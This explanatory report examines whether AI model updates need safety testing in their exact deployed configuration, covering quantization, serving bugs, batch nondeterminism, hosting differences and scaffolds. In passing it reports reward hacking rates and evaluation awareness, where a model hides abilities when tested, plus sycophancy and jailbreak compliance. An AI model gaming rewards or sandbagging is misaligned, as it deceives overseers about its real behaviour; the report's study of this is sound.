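# Whether safety-relevant AI model updates need testing in the exact configuration in which they are deployed

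## What an AI model update changes and what counts as its deployed configuration

An AI model update changes some part of an AI system that people already use. Strictly speaking, the model is only the weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. People use a product such as ChatGPT, in which other software runs the weights on particular chips, adds standing instructions, connects tools and blocks some inputs and outputs. Developers test updates before release, but they typically report the safety results for the model, while users interact with the whole system, as *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* points out. Developers and researchers disagree about how closely the tested system has to match the one in use.

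A single routine release can include several configurations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 came to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 together with "Intelligent UI", an interface that mixes text with diagrams, calculators and games. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans used GPT-6 Sol. The Free and Go plans, which got the update from the next day, used GPT-6 Luna. People who picked the "Pro" reasoning option stayed on GPT-6 Astra, without the new interface. OpenAI did not change the models in Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming. The release therefore included three combinations of model and interface, not counting the reasoning levels that users could choose.

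A developer can change any of ten parts in an update of this kind. The table's dated examples come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*; the others are illustrations.

| Part | What it is | An ordinary change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers; a saved version of them is a checkpoint | OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress better (October 2025) |
| Number format | The precision at which a computer stores those numbers; lowering it is quantization | A hosting company stores 16-bit weights in 8 bits |
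| Serving software and hardware | The chips and compilers that run the model | A hosting company moves a model to another make of chip |
| Settings | How randomly the model picks words, how long it may reason | OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking (January 2026) |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages | OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational (January 2026) |
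| Tools and scaffold | What the model can call, and the software that splits tasks or combines several calls | OpenAI removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from the GPT-5.5 models (May 2026) |
| Memory | What the system keeps from earlier conversations | A chatbot starts to draw on last year's chats |
| Safety filters | Separate classifiers or rules that can block an input or output | An operator loosens a filter that blocked too many medical questions |
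| Routing | The rule that decides which model answers | OpenAI sent chats with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model (October 2025) |
| Users | Who reaches the system, and through which plan or app | OpenAI opened GPT-5.4 mini to Free and Go users (March 2026) |

The *deployed configuration* is the full combination of model weights, serving system, settings, prompts, tools, safety filters and product surface that users interact with. For estimates of how often harm occurs, the list should also include the users. They are not an engineering component, but the same chatbot may do more harm among people in a crisis than among accountants checking a formula.

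*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) already treated models as only one part of the systems that need evaluation. *R-BED* (2026) uses the term "configured system" for much the same idea and adds permissions, which matter once a system can send emails or move money. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. The model layer includes the weights and quantization, though an engineer might equally well assign quantization to the serving system. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing, and the surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the programming interface (API). The paper's definition of a "silent update" includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier, even if every weight stays the same.

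A model's name does not identify its exact configuration. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the identifier "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has used it for several versions of the underlying model. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned identifiers of some kind, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. Even with a dated name, outsiders cannot tell from the name which system prompts and filters are in use.

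There may also be no single company that knows the whole list. One firm may train the model, a second may host it, and a third may add company documents and filters, before users set their own preferences. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can typically see and control only its own part. What counts as a single part also depends on who is looking. An outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as one component, while the people who run it see several.

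### The rate of harm in a given configuration

The list c describes a configuration, with one entry for each row of the table. For a given kind of harm, r(c) is the share of responses in which that harm occurs when people use configuration c. A test yields r(tested), or an estimate of it, but the people deciding on a release need r(deployed).

How closely the tested version must match the deployed one depends on the decision. Suppose a developer will tolerate a certain harm in at most 10 of every 100,000 responses. If the measured rate is 2, the true rate could be up to five times as high and still be acceptable, but if the measured rate is 9, a true rate one-fifth higher would exceed the limit. For this reason, no single *equivalence margin* suits every release. An equivalence margin is the largest difference between two versions that the parties agree in advance to disregard.

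Gaps of this size occur in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training by means the designers did not want), and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test and live environments. Under the example's limit of 10, the model would have passed the test despite exceeding the limit in use.

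There are good reasons to doubt that each part of c adds a fixed amount to r, so a developer may not be able to test the parts separately and add up the results. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports on 180 transcripts from three leading models run under four set-ups. One set-up used a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. The prompt raised one model to the top of the scale on that measure but had no measurable effect on another, so testing it on the first model would not have reliably predicted its effect on the second.

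The same paper expresses the general argument as a formula, B = f(M, S, C). Deployed behaviour B depends on the weights M, the scaffolding S (prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and the context C (users, task and oversight). For example, two medical advice systems could have identical weights but handle a question about a drug interaction differently. One passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Since M is the same in both, no test of M alone can distinguish them. The formula has no separate term for the serving system, which the list c includes, but the same reasoning applies to it.

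Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical failure caused by the interaction of a system's parts. An employee tells his company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the result as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a passing complaint. The database, the classifier and the model might each look fine when tested separately.

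### Which updates are safety-relevant

An update is safety-relevant if it can change the rate or severity of some harm, whatever the developer intended. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. A GPT-4o update two months earlier, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, had also seemed fairly subtle to OpenAI.

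Changes made for cost or speed qualify too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, which left one entry of c at an unintended value until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. It is unknown whether this affected any harm.

An update can also reduce some harms while increasing others, so r needs a separate value for each. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model from May 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in fields like medicine and law. The same release made ChatGPT more personal, at first only for Plus and Pro users on the web. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that such changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

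The word "can" makes the definition broad, deliberately so, because before testing nobody knows whether the rate has moved. It is broader than "substantial modification", the term with legal consequences in the European Union's AI Act. A cheap first check is to count how often the old and new versions treat the same request differently. *RADE* (2026) defines this drift as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

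where x is a request and g the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a human or authorising an action. A value above zero need not be bad, since the new version may be better. If the harm consists in choosing the wrong type of outcome, and the mix of requests stays the same, r cannot have changed by more than D. That ceiling is of little use for rare harms: a drift of 1% leaves room for 1,000 additional cases per 100,000. The measure also misses an answer that has become dangerous while remaining an answer, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring of the content.

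### The kinds of test and their usual order

Developers combine several kinds of test, broadly in the order that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI first tries many small training adjustments separately, then merges them into one candidate and evaluates it. A test of components together rather than one by one is called an *integration test*.

The developer then runs *offline evaluations*, which test the candidate on stored or written prompts without affecting real users. A *regression test* repeats earlier tests to check whether the change broke something that worked. In *replay*, another offline method, the developer gives the candidate the openings of past real conversations and judges its next response. Expert staff then talk to the candidate to look for faults that the automated scores miss. Safety evaluations check, among other things, whether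 the candidate helps people with harmful requests. For the most capable models or risky new products, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail.

Live trials come next. OpenAI's list includes an *A/B test*, which randomly gives a small number of users the old or the new version and compares the results. Other developers may use a *shadow run*, in which the new model processes live inputs but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. A *canary release* sends the update to a small share of users or servers first while engineers watch for problems. A *staged rollout* widens the release in steps, with a check before each one.

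Over this sequence, r(tested) generally moves closer to r(deployed). An offline evaluation may share only the weights and a few settings with the product. An A/B test can share every entry of c, including the kind of people who use the product, but any problems the earlier tests missed can then affect real people. A shadow run avoids most of that risk because users don't see its outputs, so it can't be used to measure how they react.

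### Predicting use and finding the worst case

Williams and colleagues distinguish estimating how often a model will misbehave in use from stress-testing it in situations that are very unlikely to come up in live traffic. Only the first requires the tested configuration to match the deployed one. It predicts r(deployed), so any difference between the two configurations could cause error.

An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do has reason to test a configuration that differs from the deployed one. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, the evaluator may switch off the safety filters, supply better tools and allow far more computing time than any customer gets. The tested configuration should then be at least as capable as anything a determined user could assemble. An exact copy of the product would be a poor choice for this test because its filters could hide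 what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, provides for tests of the "full extent" of a model's capabilities and, separately, for an assessment of how likely severe harm is in deployment with the safeguards in place. A red team that attacks the finished product with its filters on is therefore testing the deployed configuration, no matter how unusual its prompts are. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the framework was being revised.

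Both purposes suffer if the model behaves differently when tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a forecast too optimistic and can lead a model to hide an ability that a worst-case test was meant to reveal. The framework's remedy for a hidden ability is to draw it out better or to use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of it.

### Three positions on how closely a test must match

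Some researchers and institutes recommend testing the whole configuration. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the intended model, prompt and scaffold together, because safety scores from direct use of a model did not carry over to scaffolded versions. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters, in an environment isolated from live services. Applied strictly, this reasoning requires a new test whenever any entry of c changes. It is most persuasive if small changes can change r a lot and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

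Another approach is to test the model and treat the result as a proxy for the products built on it. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing safety report for o3 because the underlying model was the same. This approach is more practical than testing every configuration in depth, which no developer can do when three options for each of the ten parts give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations. Most of those configurations also share the same weights, so finding a fault in the weights may be more useful than finding one in a single product. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who reject the inference from model to deployment, still regard model tests as useful for what they measure. The proxy works to the extent that the remaining parts change r only slightly or in a known direction.

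A third view is that testing should be scaled to the size of the change and the possible harm. Singapore AISI also partly holds this view, since it wants the likelihood and impact of each risk to determine how much testing a system gets. *R-BED* directs effort according to the consequences of an error as well as its frequency. OpenAI uses quick, scalable evaluations for frequent releases and periodic deeper ones to check whether the quick ones still work. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in capability, a measured drift in behaviour, or the replacement of a component should trigger disclosure or renewed evaluation. Anyone who adopts such a scheme has to judge how large a change is before running the test that would measure it.

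## Differences in the serving system: number formats, chips, compilers and routing

The size of a change to the serving system is sometimes a poor guide to its effect. Engineers move a model to cheaper chips, or store its numbers in fewer bits, to give users the same answers at lower cost. These updates look small and involve no retraining, so developers who scale their testing to the size of a change would probably check them lightly. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support a light check for some of them, such as a move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

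### From scores to a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, then

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The software usually discards the least likely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score instead. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes scores for the next one.

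Computers store these scores with limited precision. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Suppose "Yes" scores 10.01 and "No" scores 10.03. In bf16, both round to 10.0 because they are closer to it than to the next available value, 10.0625. A 32-bit format has steps of about a millionth in that range, so it keeps the scores distinct. At temperature zero, a system that compares the scores in 32-bit will answer "No", while one that compares them in bf16 has to break a tie with an arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary.

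With random sampling, the rounding hardly matters for this one token. If these were the only two candidates and the temperature were 1, rounding would change the probability of "No" from 50.5% to 50%. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a reply that begins with "No" will continue differently from one that begins with "Yes". Refusals may be especially sensitive to this. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models' refusal behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

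### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good whichever chips produce them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three overlapping faults kept the company from meeting that standard in August and September 2025.

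One was a routing error that began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

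Some users were affected much more than average, because the server that handled one message usually handled the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms on 18 September.

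Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a configuration to its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

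The history of the remaining fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The cause resembled the rounding example above. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32-bit to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and the system sometimes dropped that token. The engineers added a workaround.

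In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch in precision. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test on those would have passed.

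Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit, which slightly reduced efficiency.

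Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deployed changes to small canary groups first. The benchmarks missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change. Anthropic does not separately explain in its postmortem why the canary groups failed to reveal the faults. A small group would have contained few examples of an error that affected under 1% of requests, and the routing error became widespread only when the distribution of traffic changed, more than three weeks after the error first appeared.

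In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. Such a test might have caught the compiler fault, although the fault's erratic behaviour would have made this harder. The routing error is a better argument for checking the production system, since each server could have worked as intended for the requests it was meant to receive.

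The postmortem describes degraded quality, but Anthropic published no rates of refusal or harmful output for the affected period, so the incident does not show whether Claude became less safe. It does show that a serving system can change for weeks without the developer understanding what has happened. It also shows that an auditor's findings can depend on how they access the model. Neither the corrupted output nor the compiler fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an auditor testing Claude there would have missed both.

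### Batch size and temperature zero

Even a system without bugs can give different answers to the same request at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches to use their chips fully, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to changes in batch size.

Because computers round after each step, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were bit-for-bit identical, even though many engineers believed that a chip's parallel cores finished in an unpredictable order and so added their results differently each time.

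The order of addition changes with the batch size. When a batch is large, each core can handle its share of the requests and compute each sum from start to finish. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Users therefore see variation they can't control or predict, although the server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

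Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this software increased the time needed to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

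The batch can also affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) sent 520 harmful requests to the small model SmolLM2-1.7B in batches of eight, then repeated the test with the requests in a different order. With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, 35 requests switched between refusal and non-refusal across the two runs, compared with one in the 16-bit version.

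Yet the overall refusal rate hardly changed, because the model refused 15 requests only in the original order and 20 only in the new one. A regression test that requires every answer to stay the same will raise false alarms, and one correct refusal is weak evidence that the system will refuse the same request later. It makes more sense to compare the refusal rate r(c) over many requests, because it is more stable.

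### Quantization and refusals

Quantization usually changes a model far more than adding numbers in a different order. Developers typically evaluate a model with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space, so people can run it on a laptop or phone. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy with a single command, and Kaya observes that people usually check only whether it is still capable.

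Early results were fairly reassuring. According to Abbas and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined eight aspects of trustworthiness in compressed models and found moderate quantization largely benign. Newer studies mostly agree about 8-bit copies. After correcting for the number of tests, Kaya found no significant change in harmful or compliant responses in any of three models at 8 bits. Abbas and colleagues estimated that harmful compliance fell by 1 percentage point at 8 bits across eight models with fewer than two billion weights each.

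At 4 bits, the results depend heavily on the rounding method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. Some versions used formats from llama.cpp, popular software for running models on personal computers. The names of these formats begin with Q and the nominal number of bits. Other versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The last column of the table counts the versions in which refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved.

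| Format | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusals, any model (points) | Refusal loss with stable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 | 1 of 6, plus a borderline case |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 | 3 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 | 4 of 6 |

The two right-hand columns score refusals differently, so they don't match exactly. In the most extreme case, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 points less often than the original, but its main quality score rose by more than 8 points, so anyone checking only quality would have approved it. Kadadekar used other language models to judge the answers, and no humans labelled them. A second judge model agreed with the first on about 90% of the answers it rechecked, and all ten worrying cases remained after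 the recheck.

Kaya's experiments help explain why the method matters so much. Given 400 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and a standard 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction in a different test. Kaya forced the first eight tokens of each reply to be compliant, and the 4-bit copy then continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya, the only human labeller, estimated the increase at 19.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 33.4. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

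To find out whether any disturbance of this size would have done the same, Kaya built altered models in the form

W + aE

where W is the original weights, E is the actual rounding error and a is a multiplier. At a = 1, the model has the same error as the 4-bit copy. At a = ½, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, although a standard check of how well it predicted text showed almost no change. At a = −1, which reverses the error, the estimated effect also reversed, though not by enough to be significant alone. Six random errors of the same size as E had an average effect close to zero. The direction of the change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of predictive ability would have told a developer which copies needed a closer look, which is a problem for any rule that assigns tests according to the size of a change.

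Even knowing the name of the quantization method isn't enough to predict its effect on safety. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused plain harmful requests about 21 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya made a GPTQ copy of the same model with different software, and it complied with jailbreaks about 5 points less often. The prompts differed, so both results could be right, but nobody could have predicted one from the other. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the safer of two 4-bit methods depended on the model. On their set of 1,067 difficult questions, QUIK left Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers at about 93%, while AWQ reduced it to 89.5%. For Mistral 7B, AWQ reduced the share by less than 2 points and QUIK by more than 8.

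The average effect at 4 bits may be modest. Abbas and colleagues used labels from two human annotators to correct their automatic scores for a 4-bit format called NF4. They estimated that harmful compliance rose from 28.0% to 30.6% across their eight small models, about half the increase they would have estimated from a simple search for refusal phrases. Their estimate assumes that answers the automatic tools put in the same category are equally likely to be harmful before and after quantization, and their 100 labelled answers were too few to confirm this. They also cite Prasad and Pal (2026), who found that 4-bit quantization had little effect on the safety of most models and that changing the temperature had larger effects.

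The average change was small, but among the same eight models the change in non-refusals ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 18.5. Given that range, I think it is sensible to follow Kaya's advice to use 8 bits where memory allows and compare each 4-bit copy with its original. However, these studies tested refusals in models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the far bigger models that companies serve from data centres.

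### Bias and truthfulness

Tests of refusals can miss other effects. *QuantiBias* (2026) compared versions of larger models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, some with little more than one bit per weight. Refusals and multiple-choice bias scores stayed flat while bias in open-ended writing rose, so a version could pass the usual checks and still give users more biased text. However, *QuantiBias* cites Rath and Maliakkal (2026), who found that 3-bit quantization turned between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased answers on a common multiple-choice bias test into stereotypical ones. At 4 bits, Abbas and colleagues found significant changes on that test in only two of eight models. Those changes were in opposite directions and smaller than 3 points.

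Truthfulness seems to survive 4-bit quantization fairly well. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) asked models to judge true and false statements and found little change with AWQ or GPTQ on most types of statement. In one 2-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell by up to 40%, but another 2-bit version that stored the weights differently avoided much of the loss. The quantization method also mattered at 2 bits in safety tests by Kharinaev and colleagues. Human experts rated 7.4% of the original Llama's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of those from a 2-bit version made with QUIP#. In the automated ratings, a 2-bit version made with AQLM was safer than a 4-bit version made with QUIP#.

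The scoring method can change whether quantization appears to help or harm accuracy. Abbas and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2-1.7B could pick a correct answer over an invented one. 4-bit quantization appeared to improve accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but accuracy fell by 13.6 points when they showed the model both answers as lettered options, with the correct one always first. Quantization had changed how strongly models preferred an option because of its position. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they found no significant change in any of the eight models when they scored the answers separately.

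### One model, several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host it. Each host chooses its own number format, serving software, context window and safety filters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied a sample of hosted services for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other open-weight models, and found that services under the same model name can behave differently.

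Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, came to a similar view after users complained. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) described Kimi K2's performance as inconsistent across hosts and offered a public test to compare them. The test concentrates on tool calls, which are requests a model sends to other software, for example to search a database. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's own prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. It checks both whether the model called a tool and what the call contained.

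Moonshot investigated further and published its findings in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the release of Kimi K2.6. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began to enforce a temperature of 1.0 on its own service when the model reasons before answering. Sampling settings did not explain all the discrepancies. On one benchmark, results differed starkly between Moonshot's service and another host's, and after testing various providers the company described such differences as "widespread".

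A mismatch can also come from the chat template, a small text file that arranges the conversation into the format a model expects. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes trying to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The resulting advice was to use copies of Kimi K2 with an updated template. Two hosts could therefore have identical weights and the same serving program and still differ because one downloaded the model before the correction.

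Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other hosts are worse, although it also cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that favoured its service for tool calls. Moonshot's newer set of six checks covers settings, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long mathematical answers are meant to expose quantization damage and memory faults that short tests miss. None of the six checks measures refusals or harmful compliance, so they don't directly estimate how much safety varies between hosts. Outsiders can also use statistical tests to check whether two services are running the same model, but those tests don't measure harm either.

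The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a host could repeat them after a major change to its serving system. Adding a safety comparison would take modest extra work, since Kaya needed only 400 to 562 prompts per test to detect shifts of 6 to 10 points in small models. That sample would be far too small to detect harms that occur a few times in 100,000 responses. For those, a host would need much more traffic or a way to find the risky cases first.

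## Differences around the model: prompts, tools, safety filters and product variants

A developer can change how a chatbot behaves without changing its weights or servers, by editing the system prompt, connecting a tool or adjusting a filter. These edits may take only minutes, so companies make many of them, and repeating every safety test each time would be expensive. The evidence suggests that many of these edits have little effect on average, but that it is hard to predict which models or kinds of harm will be exceptions.

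### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University compared six models in direct use, with one call per question, and in three scaffolds. In the first, a common design called ReAct, the model reasoned, used a tool and looked at the result, for up to five rounds. The second added a critic, another copy of the model that checked the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content and could prompt one revision. The third, map-reduce, split each task into smaller questions, answered these in separate calls to the same model and combined the answers in a final call.

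Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A set of 500 opinion questions tests for sycophancy, here meaning picking whichever answer suits the user's stated views. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound similar. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The analysis covered 60,112 scored answers.

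The table shows the share of safe answers in direct use and how many percentage points that share changed in each scaffold. The last column covers only sycophancy, where a plus sign means less sycophancy.

| Model | Direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
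| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Gringras's study of mismatches between intended and actual configurations had one of its own. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras discarded the 2,000 records and Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy result. Sycophancy was the hardest benchmark, so Gemini 3 Pro's overall figures look better than they would have with it included.

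Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The way it divided the questions probably explains much of this. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but each worker received only its part of the task. For example, a question might describe an old man and a young man in a pharmacy and ask which of them is forgetful, with "cannot be determined" among the options. A worker that receives only "Which of the two men seems more forgetful?" may well pick one. The final call receives the original question and its options, but it also has the worker's biased answer to work from.

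Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see which workers received the options. The options were present in 75 of the original questions, but they reached none of the first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt in a test on 200 questions. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek and Mistral each recovered just under two-thirds, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered none. The added text also told the workers to consider the options, so the test can't separate the effect of the options from that of the instruction.

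ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point equivalence margin that Gringras had set in advance. Both scaffolds give the model the complete question. ReAct also changed little about how the models worked. They used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs, and in the rest they answered in one call, much as they did in direct use. Their only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question. Agents that search the web or read a company's files might behave less like a model used directly.

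The critic's small average effect also combines larger changes that partly cancelled out. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points. On BBQ, it made models slightly better at saying "cannot be determined" when the passage did not contain the answer, but reduced their accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when it did. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed this. Gringras could establish equivalence for the critic on only one of the four benchmarks.

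On the same sycophancy questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers under a map-reduce scaffold fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Anyone who had tested only Llama 4 would have concluded that the scaffold generally reduces sycophancy.

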